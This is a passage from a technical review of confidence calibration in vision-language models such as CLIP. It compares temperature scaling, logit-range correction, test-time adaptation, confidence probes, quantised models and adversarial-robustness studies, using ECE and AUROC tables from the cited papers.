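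Multiplying by γ is the same as using a temperature of 1/γ. If tuning increases a class's average distance from 0.5 to 0.8, γ is 0.74 and the temperature is 1.35. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.30 and 0.27, this lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.90. The method sets γ to 1 for tuned classes, so their confidences don't change. It needs the names of the new classes but no pictures of them, so it can be used as soon as someone adds a class.

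The correction lowered average ECE on new classes for all seven tuning methods. For CoOp, ECE fell from 0.138 to 0.070, slightly lower than with the temperature fitted on labelled pictures of those classes. ECE fell less for methods where it was already lower, from 0.063 to 0.048 for CoCoOp and only from 0.044 to 0.043 for KgCoOp. The correction also lowered ECE from 0.133 to 0.104 after FLYP, which fine-tunes both encoders.

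The formula isn't fitted to data, so the correction can easily be too strong or too weak. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nine tuning methods. The correction lowered average ECE on new classes from 0.060 to 0.047, but raised it from 0.037 to 0.050 for MMRL, a newer method that was already well calibrated.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

The previous experiments changed the classes, but *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) changed the images instead. It fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in five ways, chose each model's temperature by its ECE on ImageNet, and tested each model on five shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions.

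| Fine-tuning method | ECE on ImageNet | Average ECE on five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.088 → 0.046 | 0.219 → 0.126 |
| FLYP (keeps CLIP's contrastive loss) | 0.064 → 0.039 | 0.184 → 0.122 |
| LP-FT (trains a new last layer first) | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.147 → 0.098 |
| Lipsum-FT (adds a penalty during training) | 0.038 → 0.038 | 0.091 → 0.100 |
| CaRot (their own method) | 0.047 → 0.040 | 0.079 → 0.093 |

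Scaling helped the three models with the largest errors under shift and hurt the two with the smallest. After scaling, CaRot's ECE fell from 0.058 to 0.044 on renditions but rose on the other four sets, including from 0.124 to 0.152 on ImageNet-A. CaRot was probably underconfident on ImageNet and renditions, so scaling raised its confidence, which helped on those two sets but hurt on the harder ones.

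CLIP without fine-tuning or scaling had an average ECE of 0.074 on the shifted sets, lower than any fine-tuned model, scaled or not. But its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 62.6% for CaRot. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet may therefore make it more accurate but less well calibrated on unfamiliar images.

CaRot adds two things to FLYP's contrastive loss. One is a penalty that makes the image encoder spread pictures over more independent directions. The other is *self-distillation*, in which the model learns to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself. These are softer than the labels and reflect how hard each picture is. Oh and colleagues motivate both additions with an upper bound on calibration error under shift:

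target error ≤ source calibration error + d/σ + Δ + sampling error

Here *d* is the number of features, σ is the smallest singular value of their normalised covariance matrix, and Δ is the lowest combined error that a single predictor could reach on both kinds of data. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Each normalised feature has a variance of 1, so σ is at most 1 and the second term is at least *d*, while the error on the left never exceeds 1.

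In the experiments, which are better evidence, almost all of the improvement came from self-distillation. Adding it to the contrastive loss lowered average ECE on the shifted sets from 0.184 to 0.077, while adding only the penalty that spreads out image embeddings lowered ECE to 0.180.

### When tuning stretches the output scores

Tuning often makes CLIP overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, attribute this to an increase in the range of the logits, the difference between the highest and the lowest. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the right class's lead grows, even when the answer is already right, so minimizing it favors a wider range.

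In the tuned models that Murugesan and colleagues examined, the range of the logits grew as calibration got worse, while the logit vectors got shorter. Earlier work had attributed poor calibration to the length of the logit vector, but adding the same number to every logit can make the vector longer without changing any probability.

Their remedy, sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS), runs both the original and the tuned CLIP on each picture. It then shrinks or stretches the tuned logits *l* so that their range matches that of the original logits *l₀*:

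l′ = (R₀ / R) × (l − min l) + min l₀

*R₀* is the range of the original logits and *R* is the range of the tuned ones. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the effect is the same as a temperature of *R*/*R₀* for that picture. If the original range is 10 and the tuned range is 15, the temperature is 1.5. The method needs no labels, but it needs a second set of scores for every picture.

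CLIP was tuned on 16 pictures per ImageNet class and tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Original CLIP had an average ECE of 0.048 on these four sets. SaLS lowered the average ECE of CoOp, which trains a prompt, from 0.066 to 0.049. It also lowered the ECE of two methods that train small additions to CLIP's embeddings instead, TaskRes (from 0.075 to 0.062) and CLIP-Adapter (from 0.078 to 0.044). CLIP-Adapter reduced accuracy from 57% to 51%, and SaLS could not reverse this drop because it doesn't change any answers.

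Shrinking the logit range can also worsen calibration. Halving the range of CoOp's logits raised ECE from 0.078 to 0.244 for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

Confidence also depends on how the logits are spread within their range. Logits of 10, 9 and 0 have the same range as logits of 10, 1 and 0, but the first set gives a confidence of 0.73 and the second more than 0.999. Tuning can therefore make a model far more confident without changing the range, and SaLS would then leave the logits unchanged.

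### Models that change during testing

Test-time adaptation creates a harder problem, because the model's scores can change from one picture to the next. A method called TPT makes 64 altered copies of each test picture, for example by cropping, and takes one training step on the prompt before answering. It has no labels to learn from, so it reduces the *entropy* of the predictions instead. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

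H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of a model's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability. Reducing entropy makes the model more confident, but without labels, nothing ensures that the extra confidence matches the model's accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues isolated this effect on ImageNet-A by looking only at images for which adaptation did not change the model's prediction. These made up 61% to 90% of the set across the four methods they analysed. Accuracy on these images therefore could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and ECE by 0.086 to 0.203.

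They then compared temperature scaling fitted on source data with SaLS and their own method, Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration (ZAEC). The table gives ECE for TPS and TDA, two of the five adaptation methods they tested. TPS shifts the class embeddings for each picture, and TDA compares each picture with stored features of earlier test pictures.

| Method and correction | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
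|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| TPS, uncorrected | 0.343 | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.348 | 0.285 |
| TPS, temperature | 0.204 | 0.146 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| TPS, SaLS | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.137 | 0.308 | 0.251 |
| TPS, ZAEC | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.016 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| TDA, uncorrected | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.119 | 0.109 |
| TDA, temperature | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
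| TDA, SaLS | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| TDA, ZAEC | 0.088 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling halved the average expected calibration error (ECE) of TPS, which was badly overconfident on every dataset. It also lowered ECE for TDA on three datasets, but raised it from 0.015 to 0.110 on artistic renditions.

This reversal most likely happened because TDA was overconfident on those three sets but almost perfectly calibrated on renditions. If the temperature lowered average confidence by about 10 points on each set, it would have removed most of the error on ImageNet-V2 but left the model about 10 points underconfident on renditions.

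TDA was probably well calibrated on renditions only because its extra confidence happened to offset underconfidence in the original CLIP. When ZAEC brought confidence back down towards the original CLIP's level, ECE on renditions rose from 0.015 to 0.045.

The same pattern appears across all five of the study's methods and all 15 datasets. Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 60 of the 61 cases where ECE started above 0.05, and raised it in 10 of the 14 where it started below. The threshold is almost the same for CLIP without adaptation. Accuracy predicts the effect of scaling much less well for adapted models than for unadapted CLIP. Scaling raised ECE in only 7 of the 15 cases with accuracy above 80%, since an adapted model can be very accurate and still overconfident.

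These results may understate what temperature scaling can do. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, scaling reduced the ECE of TPS only from 0.236 to 0.121. A temperature fitted on the adapted model's own scores for similar photographs should normally leave a much smaller error, so the temperature used was probably a poor match for the scores TPS produced during testing.

ZAEC sets a separate temperature for each picture. If adaptation lowered the prediction's entropy, ZAEC uses the smallest temperature that restores the original value. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. Unlike SaLS, it uses every class's probability. On the four ImageNet variants, it had the lowest average ECE for all five adaptation methods, between 0.056 and 0.082, compared with 0.067 to 0.141 for temperature scaling.

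This works only if the original CLIP's uncertainty is a good reference. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the original CLIP was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.051. The adaptation method DPE raised its confidence and lowered the ECE to 0.017. ZAEC then undid this improvement, raising the ECE to 0.054.

Because SaLS, ZAEC and distance-aware calibration don't use the same temperature for every image, they could also improve or worsen discrimination. Their evaluations measured accuracy and calibration, which leaves their effect on discrimination open.

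### Protecting calibration during tuning

Another approach is to keep CLIP's confidence accurate during tuning. Sharifdeen and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss. The first encourages the right class to score higher than the top-scoring wrong class by a large and consistent margin. The second keeps the mean and covariance of the tuned class embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. On new classes, the penalties lowered CoOp's ECE from 0.125 to 0.048.

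M-PFT also adds two penalties, but bases them on angles between embeddings:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.4 × S + 1.4 × A

*S* is the cosine similarity between each class and its nearest neighbour, averaged over the classes, so lowering it pushes similar classes apart. *A* is the average squared angle between each tuned class embedding and its original, so lowering it keeps the classes near their original positions. Across nine tuning methods, M-PFT lowered average ECE on new classes from 0.060 to 0.039, compared with 0.042 for the penalties of Sharifdeen and colleagues.

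Ahamed and colleagues argue that tuning causes underconfidence by moving class embeddings closer together, because two classes with similar embeddings must have similar probabilities. The bound they derive is too weak to show this. With CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, it guarantees confidence below 0.9 only when two embeddings are within about 1.3 degrees of each other.

The tests of each penalty separately are more informative. With MaPLe, pushing classes apart lowered ECE on the tuned classes from 0.033 to 0.025 but raised it on new classes from 0.062 to 0.068. Keeping the embeddings near their original positions lowered ECE on new classes to 0.043, and using both penalties lowered it to 0.041. Most of the benefit for new classes therefore comes from staying close to the original CLIP, which SaLS and ZAEC also rely on.

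Both groups also tested MaPLe on the ImageNet variants. Sharifdeen and colleagues' penalties lowered average ECE on the four variants from 0.032 to 0.028. About three-quarters of that reduction came from renditions, where ECE fell from 0.031 to 0.021, while sketches hardly changed. M-PFT did better, lowering ECE from 0.039 to 0.020 on sketches, from 0.031 to 0.015 on ImageNet-V2 and from 0.031 to 0.021 on renditions. ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet together account for less than a tenth of its total improvement on ImageNet and the four variants.

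The errors in these two studies are not comparable with those in the other studies of tuned CLIP. Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69% for MaPLe on the four variants, whereas Murugesan and colleagues report 60% for the same method and CLIP size. MaPLe also started with a small error. Neither group compared its penalties with temperature scaling on these sets. The results are good evidence that the penalties can improve calibration on sketches and renditions, but they don't show whether the penalties would correct the much larger errors that fine-tuning and test-time adaptation caused elsewhere.

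## Probes trained to predict whether a vision-language model is right

Prompting a generative vision-language model to state its confidence gives poor estimates of how likely its answer is to be right. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this with five models, nearly all the stated confidences were above 0.8, whether the answers were right or wrong.

A confidence probe *f* reads the model's activations *h* instead and outputs a confidence p = σ(f(h)). With *y* set to 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, training lowers the cross-entropy:

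loss = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss rewards any pattern that accompanies right answers in the source data, even one that holds nowhere else.

Suppose half the source questions have yes-or-no answers, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 70% of the open questions. A probe that detects only the question type gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. On this data it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.66. On medical scans with the same mix of questions, the model might get 50% of the yes-or-no questions right and still 70% of the open ones. The probe's ECE is then 0.20 and its AUROC is 0.40, so it ranks answers worse than chance. A constant confidence of 0.8, the source accuracy, would also have an ECE of 0.20 on the scans, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

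Temperature scaling of a single score can't reverse a ranking in this way.

### One training set and seven test sets

Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a benchmark called VLCB to test how well probes transfer. They trained every probe on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and used 5,000 more to choose settings. They then tested the probes on 12,568 other GQA questions and on six sets that the probes had never seen:

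- **POPE** (9,000 questions) asks whether a particular object is in the picture.
- **GMAI-MMBench** (4,549) asks about medical images.
- **MMMU-Pro** contains college-level multiple-choice questions. It counts as two sets of about 1,700 questions each, one with four options per question and one with ten.
- **MME-Finance** (892) asks about financial charts.
- **LLaVA-in-the-Wild** (60) asks open-ended questions.

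These are shifts in task and domain, not style. The subject, question format and difficulty all change together, and none of the sets pairs the GQA questions with sketches or paintings of the same scenes. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about artistic renditions.

The five models were Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-VL2. GPT-5-mini graded their answers and agreed with human graders on 98.3% of the 350 answers the humans checked. Using one grader for all seven sets avoids much of the problem in Afrin and Shihab's study, where each kind of task had its own standard of correctness.

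### Comparing the picture with a black one

A vision-language model can often answer without using the picture. For example, "yellow" is usually the right answer to "What colour is the banana?", but it is wrong for a photograph of a green banana. A probe trained only on activations from normal pictures cannot directly learn whether the picture affected the answer.

The method that Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), adds this information during training:

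1. Run the model on the question and its picture, and save the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
2. Replace the picture with a black one of the same size, keep the question, and save the activations at the same position.
3. Pass both vectors through the same probe. Call the confidence with the real picture *p* and the confidence with the black one *b*.
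4. If the model's answer to the real picture was right, penalise the probe unless *p* is higher than *b* by at least a margin γ.

The penalty is a ranking loss, averaged over the right answers:

L_rank = Σ yᵢ max(0, γ − (pᵢ − bᵢ)) / Σ yᵢ

With γ = 0.1, a right answer with *p* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.75 adds 0.05 to the sum. If *b* is 0.60, the gap is already wide enough and the penalty is zero. Wrong answers add nothing, because *y* is 0. The full loss combines this with cross-entropy and the Brier score:

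L = L_cross-entropy + β L_Brier + λ L_rank

An automatic search chooses β, λ and γ. The black picture is needed only during training. After training, the probe computes a confidence score from the activations for the real picture, before the model generates any text.

Averaged over the five models, with all the test questions pooled, BICR had an ECE of 0.0709 and an AUROC of 0.786, while a plain probe had an ECE of 0.0931 and an AUROC of 0.766. The plain probe used the same kind of network and the same search budget but only a cross-entropy loss, so most of the difference should come from the extra terms in BICR's loss. Removing only the ranking term from BICR lowered its AUROC to 0.753, below the plain probe's. The ranking term therefore adds somewhere around two or three points of AUROC.

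Replacing the black picture with a white one lowered BICR's AUROC on Qwen3-VL from 0.801 to 0.678. Random noise, a blurred copy and a copy with shuffled pixels gave between 0.70 and 0.72. All four are worse than the plain probe, which uses no second picture and scored 0.772. It is unclear why white is so much worse than black, and the researchers tried these replacements on only one model.

### A probe that failed on its own training data

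One of the baselines, CCPS, did very badly on Qwen3-VL, with a pooled ECE of 0.287 and an AUROC of 0.449. CCPS slightly shifts the model's final activations in the direction that makes its answer less likely, records how the output changes, and trains a small classifier on those changes. An answer that stays the same under these shifts should be more reliable.

On Qwen3-VL, CCPS had already failed on the source dataset, GQA, where its ECE was 0.208 and its AUROC 0.516, so its poor pooled figures don't simply reflect a failure to transfer. On the other four models, its AUROC on GQA was between 0.62 and 0.76. The Qwen3-VL results also varied widely between five training runs that differed only in random seed, which points to unstable training. CCPS has the fewest parameters of any probe in the comparison, so having few parameters doesn't guarantee that a probe is reliable. Testing on held-out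 source data can catch this kind of failure before any shift is involved.

### What pooling hides

GQA and POPE make up 71% of the test questions, so pooled results mostly describe easy questions. The next table gives results for each test set, averaged over the five models. It leaves out LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which is too small for a reliable ECE. The last column shows how well P(True) ranks answers. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

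| Test set | ECE, plain probe | ECE, BICR | AUROC, plain probe | AUROC, BICR | AUROC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (source) | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.585 |
| POPE | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.563 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 0.201 | 0.145 | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.589 |
| MME-Finance | 0.248 | 0.171 | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.759 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 0.326 | 0.152 | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.726 |
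| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 0.413 | 0.195 | 0.588 | 0.593 | 0.713 |

The plain probe's calibration error was more than eight times as high on the ten-option exam questions as on GQA, and it lost most of its ability to rank answers. The probe did no worse on POPE, probably because POPE also asks short, simple questions about objects, so the new dataset was not a large shift.

On MMMU-Pro, the plain probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well with four options and with ten, as measured by AUROC, but its calibration was worse with ten. Its ECE rose from 0.326 to 0.413 because a guess is less likely to be right with ten options, and the probe's confidence did not fall enough to reflect that.

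BICR had about twice the plain probe's error on GQA and POPE, but much less error than the probe on the four harder sets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute the improvement to visual grounding, since the picture matters more for a medical scan than for a simple yes-or-no question. A simpler explanation is that BICR gives lower confidence in general. This increases error where most answers are right and reduces it where many are wrong, much as adding textures to the calibration set did for image classifiers.

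There is some evidence for the second explanation. The paper's other measures imply that, on GQA with Qwen3-VL, BICR gave a confidence above 0.5 to about 69% of the right answers, compared with about 81% for the plain probe. BICR's cross-entropy term also gives right answers less weight when they are in the majority. If 70% of the training answers are right, each right answer counts 0.43 times as much as a wrong one. With that weighting, for a group of questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, the cross-entropy term alone is lowest at a confidence of 0.79. The Brier term pulls the confidence back towards 0.9, but probably not all the way.

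Both explanations could be partly true. A useful test would be to lower the plain probe's confidence until its average on GQA matched BICR's, then compare the two on the harder sets.

Pooling also exaggerates BICR's lead in calibration. If we weight each test set's ECE by its number of questions, BICR averages 0.108, nearly the same as the plain probe's 0.111. BICR's pooled ECE is lower, at 0.071, because pooling puts answers about everyday photographs, where BICR is underconfident, into the same bins as answers to exam questions, where it is overconfident, and the errors cancel. This cancellation would not help a hospital that sends the model only scans.

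The AUROC results are similar. Within individual sets, BICR's AUROC ranges from 0.018 below the plain probe's to 0.007 above it, and is slightly lower on average. Its 0.02 lead in the pooled results must come mainly from pairs in which the right and wrong answers belong to different sets. BICR is better than the plain probe at ranking exam questions as harder than questions about photographs. That helps a service that receives a mixture of tasks, but it doesn't help find mistakes within one task.

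### When the model's own verdict ranks answers better

P(True) ranked answers poorly on GQA and POPE, but better than either probe on the financial charts and exam questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues dismiss the exam result as an accident, caused by scores bunched near the maximum on small datasets. This is hard to accept, because P(True) had an AUROC of 0.744 with DeepSeek-VL2 on the ten-option questions. There were about 1,700 of these questions, and with that many, random scores would nearly always give an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55.

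A more likely reason is that P(True) uses the finished answer, whereas BICR and the plain probe use activations from before the answer is generated. P(True) also isn't trained on GQA, so it can't have learned patterns that hold only in that dataset.

But its calibration was very poor, with an ECE of 0.574 in the same test. BICR's ECE was only 0.149, but its AUROC was 0.430, so it tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. DeepSeek-VL2 got only 11% to 19% of the questions right on the two exam sets, so a probe could get a good ECE there by assigning low confidence to nearly every answer. A constant confidence of 0.15 would give an ECE of at most about 0.04.

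### A probe for CLIP, tested on sketches

In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for CLIP that uses the list of possible classes as well as the picture. Its inputs are the embedding of the picture, the embedding of the predicted class, and a mixture of all the class embeddings, weighted by their relevance to the picture. The mixture lets the probe detect another class that closely matches the picture. For example, if CLIP labels an Eskimo dog as a Siberian husky, the probe can lower its confidence because both breeds are on the list.

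The researchers measured discrimination by the false positive rate at the cut-off where the true positive rate is 95%. Lower is better, and a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a rate of 0. The table compares the probe with CLIP's own unscaled confidence.

| Training data for the probe | Test data | CLIP's own confidence | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset's own training set | Average of 13 datasets | 0.706 | 0.299 |
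| CC12M (captioned web pictures) | Average of 12 datasets | 0.705 | 0.686 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.713 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.717 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.709 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet, then five sketches per class | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.709 | 0.544 |

When the training and test pictures came from the same dataset, the probe more than halved the false positive rate. A probe trained on web pictures kept very little of that advantage on other datasets. In the paper's table, it does better than CLIP's own confidence on eight of the 12 datasets and worse on four, although the text describes it as better on all 12. Almost all of the average gain comes from Caltech101. Without that dataset, the average gain is about 0.003.

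The list of candidate answers may be part of the problem. When the probe was trained on web pictures, the candidates were the captions in a random batch, while each test dataset has a fixed list of similar classes. Lafon and colleagues also trained a probe on the combined training sets of the 12 datasets, again with batches of captions. This probe had seen every class, but its average was 0.631, far worse than that of probes trained on a single dataset with its own list of classes.

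ImageNet-Sketch is the only test in this section that changes the style but keeps the classes. The probe kept most of its advantage on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2 but lost all of it on sketches. There it was only slightly worse than CLIP's own confidence, possibly because the researchers also gave the probe that confidence as an input for the transfer tests. A probe that used only visual features did much worse on sketches, at 0.866, so relying on them alone seems riskier when the style changes. Training on five labelled sketches per class, or 5,000 in all, restored most of the advantage.

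None of these figures measure calibration. The probe's scores cluster near 0 for right answers and near 1 for mistakes, which shows that they separate the two well, though Lafon and colleagues describe this as good calibration. The training loss makes miscalibration likely, because it multiplies the weight of each mistake by log(1 + right answers / mistakes). If CLIP is right 90% of the time, that factor is 2.3, and a picture with a 10% chance of being misclassified can be expected to get an error score of about 20%. The scores therefore need to be calibrated before they can be read as probabilities.

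### Compressed models and unusual questions

Many developers compress vision-language models to fit on phones and other small devices. One method, quantisation, stores the weights with fewer bits, which changes the model's confidence even if the pictures and questions stay the same. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small probe called the Selector could repair the damage.

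The Selector is a two-layer network whose inputs are summaries of the picture and the question, the activations that produced the first word of the answer, and the probability the model gave to the whole answer. The researchers trained it on part of VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures, and compared it with using the answer's probability alone. They used two models, Qwen2-VL and Idefics3, each at full precision and in six compressed versions.

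On VQAv2, the Selector lowered ECE in 13 of the 14 cases. With the better of two compression methods and 4-bit weights, which need about 75% less memory, ECE fell from 0.052 to 0.026 for Idefics3 and from 0.037 to 0.022 for Qwen2-VL. The exception was an 8-bit Qwen2-VL, where ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043. For Idefics3 compressed with the harsher 3-bit method, which cut accuracy from 79% to 64%, the Selector lowered ECE only from 0.079 to 0.070.

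Kurz and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the test questions with ones from AdVQA, which people wrote to fool question-answering models, and finally switched to VizWiz, which contains conversational questions and lower-quality photographs from blind people. AdVQA is adversarial only in its wording, and its pictures are unaltered. They measured coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate at 5%. On VQAv2, the Selector raised coverage from 53% to 62% for the uncompressed Idefics3 and from 70% to 72% for Qwen2-VL. The Selector continued to help as the questions became less familiar, but coverage collapsed under the most severe shift.

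The Selector's confidence stayed closely correlated with the answer's probability, which is one of its inputs, so it may be correcting that probability more than finding new evidence of mistakes. This would limit how much it can improve on the probability, but might also make it less likely to fail badly than a probe that relies on activations alone. The tests on new data measured accuracy and coverage, so they don't show whether answers given a confidence of 0.9 were still right 90% of the time on VizWiz.

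### One answer or many

Language models often choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A probe that reads the prompt before the answer starts can't predict which it will be. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that such a probe should predict μ, the model's success rate over many attempts at the question.

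They prove that the expected squared error against a single random answer has two parts. For a confidence *s*, it is

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The probe can reduce only the first part. If the model answers a question correctly on 60% of attempts, a confidence of 0.6 is perfect, but its expected squared error is still 0.24.

Yang and colleagues trained a probe on success rates for mathematics problems and used it to predict the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would be right. With the model Qwen3-8B, the probe's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.154 for predictions based on whether one sampled answer was right. One attempt predicts the result of 64 poorly because a model that fails once may still succeed on half of its attempts.

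The distinction doesn't arise in VLCB, where the models always chose the most probable next word and so always gave the same answer to a given question. But it creates another way for a probe to fail. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.6. If it always picks the most probable word, it is right every time, and a good probe learns to give a confidence near 1. If a developer switches on random sampling, the model is right only 60% of the time. The activations before the answer are identical, so the probe's confidence stays near 1. The transfer condition fails even though the pictures and questions are the same.

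### When every answer gets nearly the same score

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.999 to every answer, and 55.6% of its answers are right. Its ECE is 0.443. A calibrator can bring ECE to zero by replacing every 0.999 with 0.556. The scores are still all tied, so AUROC stays at 0.5, and a doctor would learn how often the model is right overall but not which answers to check.

The corrected score also always equals the source accuracy, so it cannot reflect a change in accuracy on the target data. If only 30% of the target answers are right, the calibrator will still output 0.556, and ECE will be 0.256.

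Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 0.999 to 0.556 with a temperature of about 31, but if most of the answers were wrong, only Platt scaling could lower it below 0.5.

A saturated score can still be useful if it varies a little. Confidences of 0.9992 and 0.9988 look the same, but their log odds are 7.13 and 6.72. Platt scaling with a slope of 5 and a suitable offset turns them into about 0.73 and 0.27. This keeps the ranking but spreads the scores out enough for an ordinary cut-off to separate them. Rounding the original scores to three decimal places would erase the difference, because both would become 0.999.

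Whether such small differences are informative depends on the model and the task. For DeepSeek-VL2 on the ten-option exam questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.744, so it did carry useful information. Platt scaling fitted on some labelled exam questions could therefore remove much of its large calibration error while keeping the good ranking. The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.402 on the same questions. Platt scaling with a negative slope could reverse that ranking, but this would raise the AUROC to only 0.598.

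The medical images in VLCB are a more typical case. The plain probe's average ECE there was 0.201 and its average AUROC was 0.638. Platt scaling with a positive slope, fitted for each model on labelled medical questions, could bring ECE close to zero, but AUROC would remain at 0.638. Improving the ranking requires new information, for example from retraining the probe on medical questions. ViLU's ranking improved with 5,000 labelled sketches, far more labels than Platt scaling needs.

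## Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker chooses each change to a picture in response to the model, and can choose again after an engineer refits the calibrator. The target distribution is therefore not fixed, so the transfer condition can hold for the altered pictures the engineer has tested and fail for the next ones. Fog, a new scanner or a change of style does not depend on the model, so an engineer can collect examples, measure calibration on them and expect the next batch to be similar. Even the naturally adversarial photographs in ImageNet-A stay the same once collected.

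*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* examines six recent defences that run while CLIP is in use. Each relied on a measurement that was supposed to differ between ordinary and altered pictures. The defences were much less robust than reported, because an attacker who takes the measurement into account can remove the difference.

### One score for two kinds of picture

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.95 to 1,000 ordinary pictures and is right on 95% of them. It gives the same score to 200 altered pictures and is right on 10% of those. It is right on 970 of the 1,200 pictures in total, so its accuracy at this score is 81%.

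A calibrator that takes only the score as input applies the same correction to both groups. When refitted on the mixture, it replaces 0.95 with 0.81, which is 0.14 too low for the ordinary pictures and 0.71 too high for the altered ones. The errors cancel, so ECE on the mixture is zero.

Altered and unaltered pictures can share a score, as easy and hard images did earlier, but here the attacker controls the proportions. If the attacker stops, the refitted calibrator is 0.14 too low on every picture with this score. If the attacker alters 1,000 pictures instead of 200, accuracy at this score falls to 52.5%, and the calibrator is 0.28 too high. Separating altered from unaltered pictures requires information beyond the score, and the attacker may be able to influence that information too.

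### The worst case over all allowed changes

Since the average over a target set is no longer well defined, researchers ask how bad calibration can get when every picture may change by a limited amount. For pictures x₁ to xₙ and a limit *R*, the worst-case calibration error is

worst-case ECE = max ECE(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ), where every change δᵢ has size at most R

With *R* = 0 this is ordinary ECE, and it can only grow as *R* grows.

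One common measure of the size of a change is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 1/255 allows each value to move by one brightness step. Another is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by one step gives an L2 norm of about 0.22.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) measures how far small input changes can shift calibration without changing any answers. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.472 when each colour value could change by at most 2/255. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift, because accuracy stayed the same.

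*Adversarial training*, or training on perturbed pictures, reduced the damage. The ECE of a ResNet-50 trained this way rose from 0.090 to 0.135 under the same limit. But training that protects a model's answers doesn't guarantee good calibration, even on unaltered pictures. A smaller network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.207 on unaltered pictures, higher than the 0.188 that its ordinary counterpart reached under attack.

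Models that generate answers have the same weakness. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) found that image changes could make confidence misleading in four vision-language models while the answer stayed the same. It also found that no probe retrained on frozen activations was both informative and robust.

### CLIP becomes surer as it gets worse

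Confidence fell on most of the shifts in earlier sections, though by less than accuracy. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that perturbation often raises confidence instead. They tested a small CLIP model on 16 datasets, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to 0.5% in the strongest of three standard tests. The entropy of the predictions also fell on most of the datasets, meaning that the model spread its probability over fewer classes while nearly all its answers were wrong.

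Entropy is closely linked to calibration here, though it is not a measure of it, because calibration error roughly equals average confidence when almost no answers are right.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the image encoder on perturbed pictures with two losses. The first is ordinary cross-entropy. The second keeps the model's output on a perturbed picture close to its output on the original. For this comparison they replace softmax probabilities with an amount of evidence for each class, computed from its cosine similarity:

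evidence for class k = exp((similarityₖ + 1) / 0.07)

Similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 give the same softmax probabilities as 0.20 and 0.17, but about four times as much evidence. A perturbation that lowered both similarities equally would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged and affect only the second loss.

The table gives average accuracy on the 16 datasets. All the fine-tuned models trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

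| Model | Unaltered pictures | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross-entropy only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Cross-entropy and matching softmax outputs | 45.1% | 28.8% |
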